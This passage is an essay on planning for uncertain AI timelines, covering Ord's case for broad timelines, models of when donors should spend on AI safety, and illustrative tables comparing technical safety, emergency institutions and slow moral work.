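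The ranking of the three dates is fragile because it depends on guesses about who will govern China and the United States in twenty years, and people are most shortsighted about questions like this. The people who made the ranking say they could easily have reached a different order on another day, and their absolute estimates for 2027 differ by a factor of five. The multiplication itself is their more lasting contribution, because someone who counts only lives saved from a takeover will undervalue work on coups and value lock-in.

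### Planning for a broad range of dates

Planning only for the most likely date would be a mistake. In early 2026 Kokotajlo's forecast implied a 28% chance that AI would match top experts at nearly everything during the current American presidential term, a 35% chance for the next term, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later. By that forecast, a government that prepared only for the next term would have a 65% chance of preparing for the wrong one.

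In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that people should take seriously the whole range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. He compares an official who picks whichever date is convenient to the mayor of a town beside a volcano. If experts see a 20% chance of an eruption next year, the mayor can't carry on as usual just because it may not erupt. Ord also argues against waiting for certainty, because by the time people can be sure that transformative AI is close, only crude emergency measures will be possible.

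He recommends hedging by devoting more effort to the possibility of AI arriving early than its probability alone would justify, because people are least prepared for it. He thinks governments, universities and civil society do too little of this. Those who already work on AI risk may do too much of it.

If AI comes in 2035, the world will be different by then. China may make its own advanced chips, today's leading companies may have gone bankrupt, and mass unemployment may have changed what voters will accept. Ord therefore advises people with long timelines to be wary of plans that depend on today's politicians and companies, and of compromising their values to please them. They should also avoid claims that will discredit them if nothing dramatic happens for years.

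Toby Ord's best example of slow work is writing a book. After *The Precipice* came out in 2020, he thought there was no time to write another, because a book takes about five years to write, publish and have an effect. He now thinks he gave this argument too much weight. He sees about a 1 in 5 chance of transformative AI within five years, so a new book would keep about 80% of the value it would otherwise have.

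The same reasoning gives a test for any slow project. If there is a chance q that AI arrives before the project produces results, the project has to be at least 1/(1 − q) times as good as one that produces results immediately. The book would have to be 1.25 times as good, and a project that takes 12 years, the wait until Ord's median date, would have to be twice as good. Many slow projects could pass this test. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years, it will remain the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. But he adds that direct work on AI is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can be a stronger reason to prefer quick work than the risk of finishing too late.

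Ord supports the case for patience with examples of efforts that grew over time. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Hundreds of people now work in AI governance, which hardly existed as a field ten years ago. But he chose these examples after they had succeeded, and plenty of organisations founded in 2009 have disappeared. Anyone choosing a slow project has to allow for the possibility that it will fail for ordinary reasons, or that advanced AI will arrive before it succeeds.

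One reader who replied to *Broad Timelines* accepted the need to consider a range of timelines but still thought most people should focus on early AI. He saw a 50% chance that AI would automate all AI research within five years, which would halve the value of Ord's book. He also argued that plans for the near future are easier to target, and that work done for early AI usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work done for late AI tends to be less useful if it comes early. MacAskill and Taylor partly agree, since researchers who come together to prepare for early AI can move on to other problems if it doesn't arrive. Another reader doubted that people are hedging well even now. He wrote that many are researching long-term problems too slowly for the work to be useful if time is short, when they could be trying to slow AI down.

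Slow research may not be wasted even if people run out of time to finish it. The forum post *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* argues that AI could complete the work, and that people can direct AI researchers better if they have already worked out part of a problem. One commenter disagreed, and thought that short timelines would still make such research about ten times less useful because deep theory takes time away from work on existing systems. A promising but mistaken theory could also send thousands of AI researchers in the wrong direction.

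### When should donors spend?

Donors can wait in a way that researchers can't, because money earns interest. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled when donors should spend for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research charity. Their model has one fund, which pays for research and for influence over how companies and governments develop AI. Spending has diminishing returns, and both research and influence lose value with age. Influence loses value especially quickly, halving in under three years in their main example, because the companies donors have influenced may fall behind others.

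For each year in which AI might arrive, the model multiplies the chance of arrival by the chance that people are prepared well enough for it to go well. It adds up the results, with a discount of 2% a year for other disasters, and finds the spending pattern that maximizes the total. The chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, so the first preparations achieve little, the next achieve a lot, and the last achieve little again.

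The table gives the best average spending each year between 2022 and 2030, as a share of the fund.

| Difficulty of making AI go well | AI expected around 2030 | Around 2040 | Around 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5% |

If AI is coming soon, a harder problem is a reason to spend faster, because the fund has little time to reach the steep part of the curve. With decades left, a harder problem is a reason to save until there is enough money to reach it. Cook and Corlouer thought that donors were spending at most 3% a year, which was too little in every case. In their model, a fund that received a year's clear warning that AI was near, and could spend a fifth of its money in that year, did 56% better than one with no warning. Surprisingly, the possibility of such a warning was a reason to spend faster beforehand rather than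 save.

These percentages are uncertain because the model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook spent as little as five minutes on some of his guesses. In an earlier, simpler model, *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best spending rate never exceeded 5% a year, even with a short timeline. Saved money can also be lost. Cook and Corlouer estimated that their community of donors had $32 billion available, of which $17 billion belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. His company, FTX, filed for bankruptcy 18 days after they published.

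In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Michael Dickens (2026) uses a simpler rule of giving the same amount every year until AI makes money irrelevant. If that will happen in five years, he should give 20% of his savings each year, and if in ten, 10%. If both are equally likely, he puts half his savings into each plan, so he gives 15% a year for five years and, if nothing has happened, 5% a year for five more. With a full range of possible dates and a median of seven years, he would start at about 20% and give less each year. The rule leaves out investment returns, which could be a serious omission.

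MacAskill and Tom Davidson expect those returns to be extraordinary. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that investments in AI could grow 10 to 100 times, and that donors could then pay for AI workers instead of waiting for charities to recruit people. According to Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, a draft by MacAskill suggested that a large donor might give away only 5% of the budget before the end of 2029. Manifund, which runs a platform for funding charitable projects, thinks it should be 30% to 50%, because other donors also own AI shares and their money will multiply too. A billion dollars would be half of all such giving this year, but might be only 1% of it later, even after growing tenfold.

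Manifund's point about learning is sound, though it has an interest in donors giving soon. Organisations take years to find out what works and to earn trust, and more money later can't make up for lost time. MacAskill has the same worry about his own plan. The need for those years is another example of serial depth, and it is a good reason to spend early on work that takes time and save money for work that AI workers could do quickly.

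### Technical, institutional or moral work?

Suppose a donor can pay for one of three programmes that cost the same. The first is technical safety work, such as testing models for hidden aims. The second would build emergency institutions: independent testers who can stop a release, compulsory reporting of dangerous incidents, and laws and inspection plans that officials draft in advance. The third is slow moral work, such as better moral education or a campaign to widen people's concern for strangers, animals and digital minds.

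The table shows how much good each programme might do if superintelligence arrives in 3, 10 or 30 years. The numbers are illustrative, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Programme | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical safety | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| Emergency institutions | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Slow moral work | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Technical work loses value on longer timelines because others will do more of it and today's systems will be out of date. Its value falls fivefold, which is between the threefold and fifteenfold differences in leverage in Cotton-Barratt's models. The institutions are worth 12 if they are in force and still fit the technology when superintelligence arrives. The assumed chance of that is a half after 3 years, two thirds after 10, because governments have had time to act, and a third after 30, because many rules will be obsolete. Moral work is worth 20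 if it succeeds in time, with no chance of that in 3 years, a 5% chance in 10 and a 50% chance in 30.

If superintelligence is three years away, technical work should come first. A researcher can test a new model this month, while even the fastest campaigns to change shared moral views have taken about twenty years. A ten-year-old who starts a new course in moral reasoning today would be only 13 when superintelligence arrived. The best institutional work would be preparing plans that officials could adopt at short notice. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that many preparations may not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines.

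If ten years remain, work on institutions is the most useful. A child who is ten now will by then be old enough to vote but too young to run a ministry, while governments will have had time to pass laws, train inspectors and correct their first mistakes. Political work that would be pointless on a three-year timeline becomes worthwhile. MacAskill and Taylor give the example of supporting candidates for junior offices, who may hold senior offices by the time AI research is automated.

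At thirty years, moral work comes first, but only if it has a fair chance of success. The pupil will be 40 by then and could be running a laboratory or a country. Wider moral concern also helps against many dangers, so it suffers less from nearsightedness than research on a particular kind of AI. But an even chance of success is a generous assumption, given how many moral campaigns fail. If the chance were below one in five, work on institutions would come first here too.

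Nobody knows which column is right, so a donor has to weigh them all. The next table shows the sum of the values, each multiplied by the chance of its timeline.

| Chance of 3, 10 and 30 years | Technical safety | Emergency institutions | Slow moral work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 35%, 15% | 7.1 | 6.4 | 1.9 |
| One third each | 5.7 | 6.0 | 3.7 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 3.4 | 5.0 | 7.2 |

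Emergency institutions are the option worth choosing on all three timelines, since they rank first or second on each and in every row of the last table. They would rank last only if the donor thought the ten-year timeline very unlikely. Some would also reduce background risk while people wait. Monitoring for new diseases and screening DNA orders would help against a pandemic next year even if superintelligence were thirty years away.

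That doesn't mean everyone should work on them, because each extra person adds less than the one before, and the differences between the programmes are often smaller than the differences in what people are good at. An excellent teacher might make a poor AI researcher. The programmes also depend on one another, since a law requiring safety tests is useless if nobody has invented good ones. In Cook and Corlouer's main results, the best plan divides money about equally between research and influence.

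Governments can also act in stages. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends acting on security when AI demonstrates a dangerous ability, and adjusting economic policy as the economy visibly changes. It treats evaluation standards, monitoring and safety research as good investments across many possible futures. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* sorts risks by urgency and by how bad the consequences could be. It recommends monitoring risks whose harm would build up slowly and leave a long time to intervene. Monitoring suits gradual job losses, but a system that could escape control on the day of its release needs safeguards beforehand.

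Some moral work might help even with three years left. Changing the views of a whole population takes decades, but persuading the few hundred people who decide how the leading companies train their models is quick. MacAskill and Taylor think that unusual concerns, such as whether digital minds can suffer, are more likely to be heard on short timelines, while people who share those concerns still work at or with these companies. But this approach leaves the public out, and a later government could easily reverse changes the public never accepted.

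The slow form can't wait for better information about AI timelines. If superintelligence is thirty years away, people can put off most technical work on it for a decade and lose little. A school programme that starts ten years late will reach today's ten-year-olds too late, and its pupils will have ten fewer years to influence anything. One commenter on *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* made a related point about the study of ageing, where researchers have to follow people for decades. Researchers studying moral education have to do the same. AI may one day analyse the data from a long trial in an afternoon, but it can't recover data that nobody collected.
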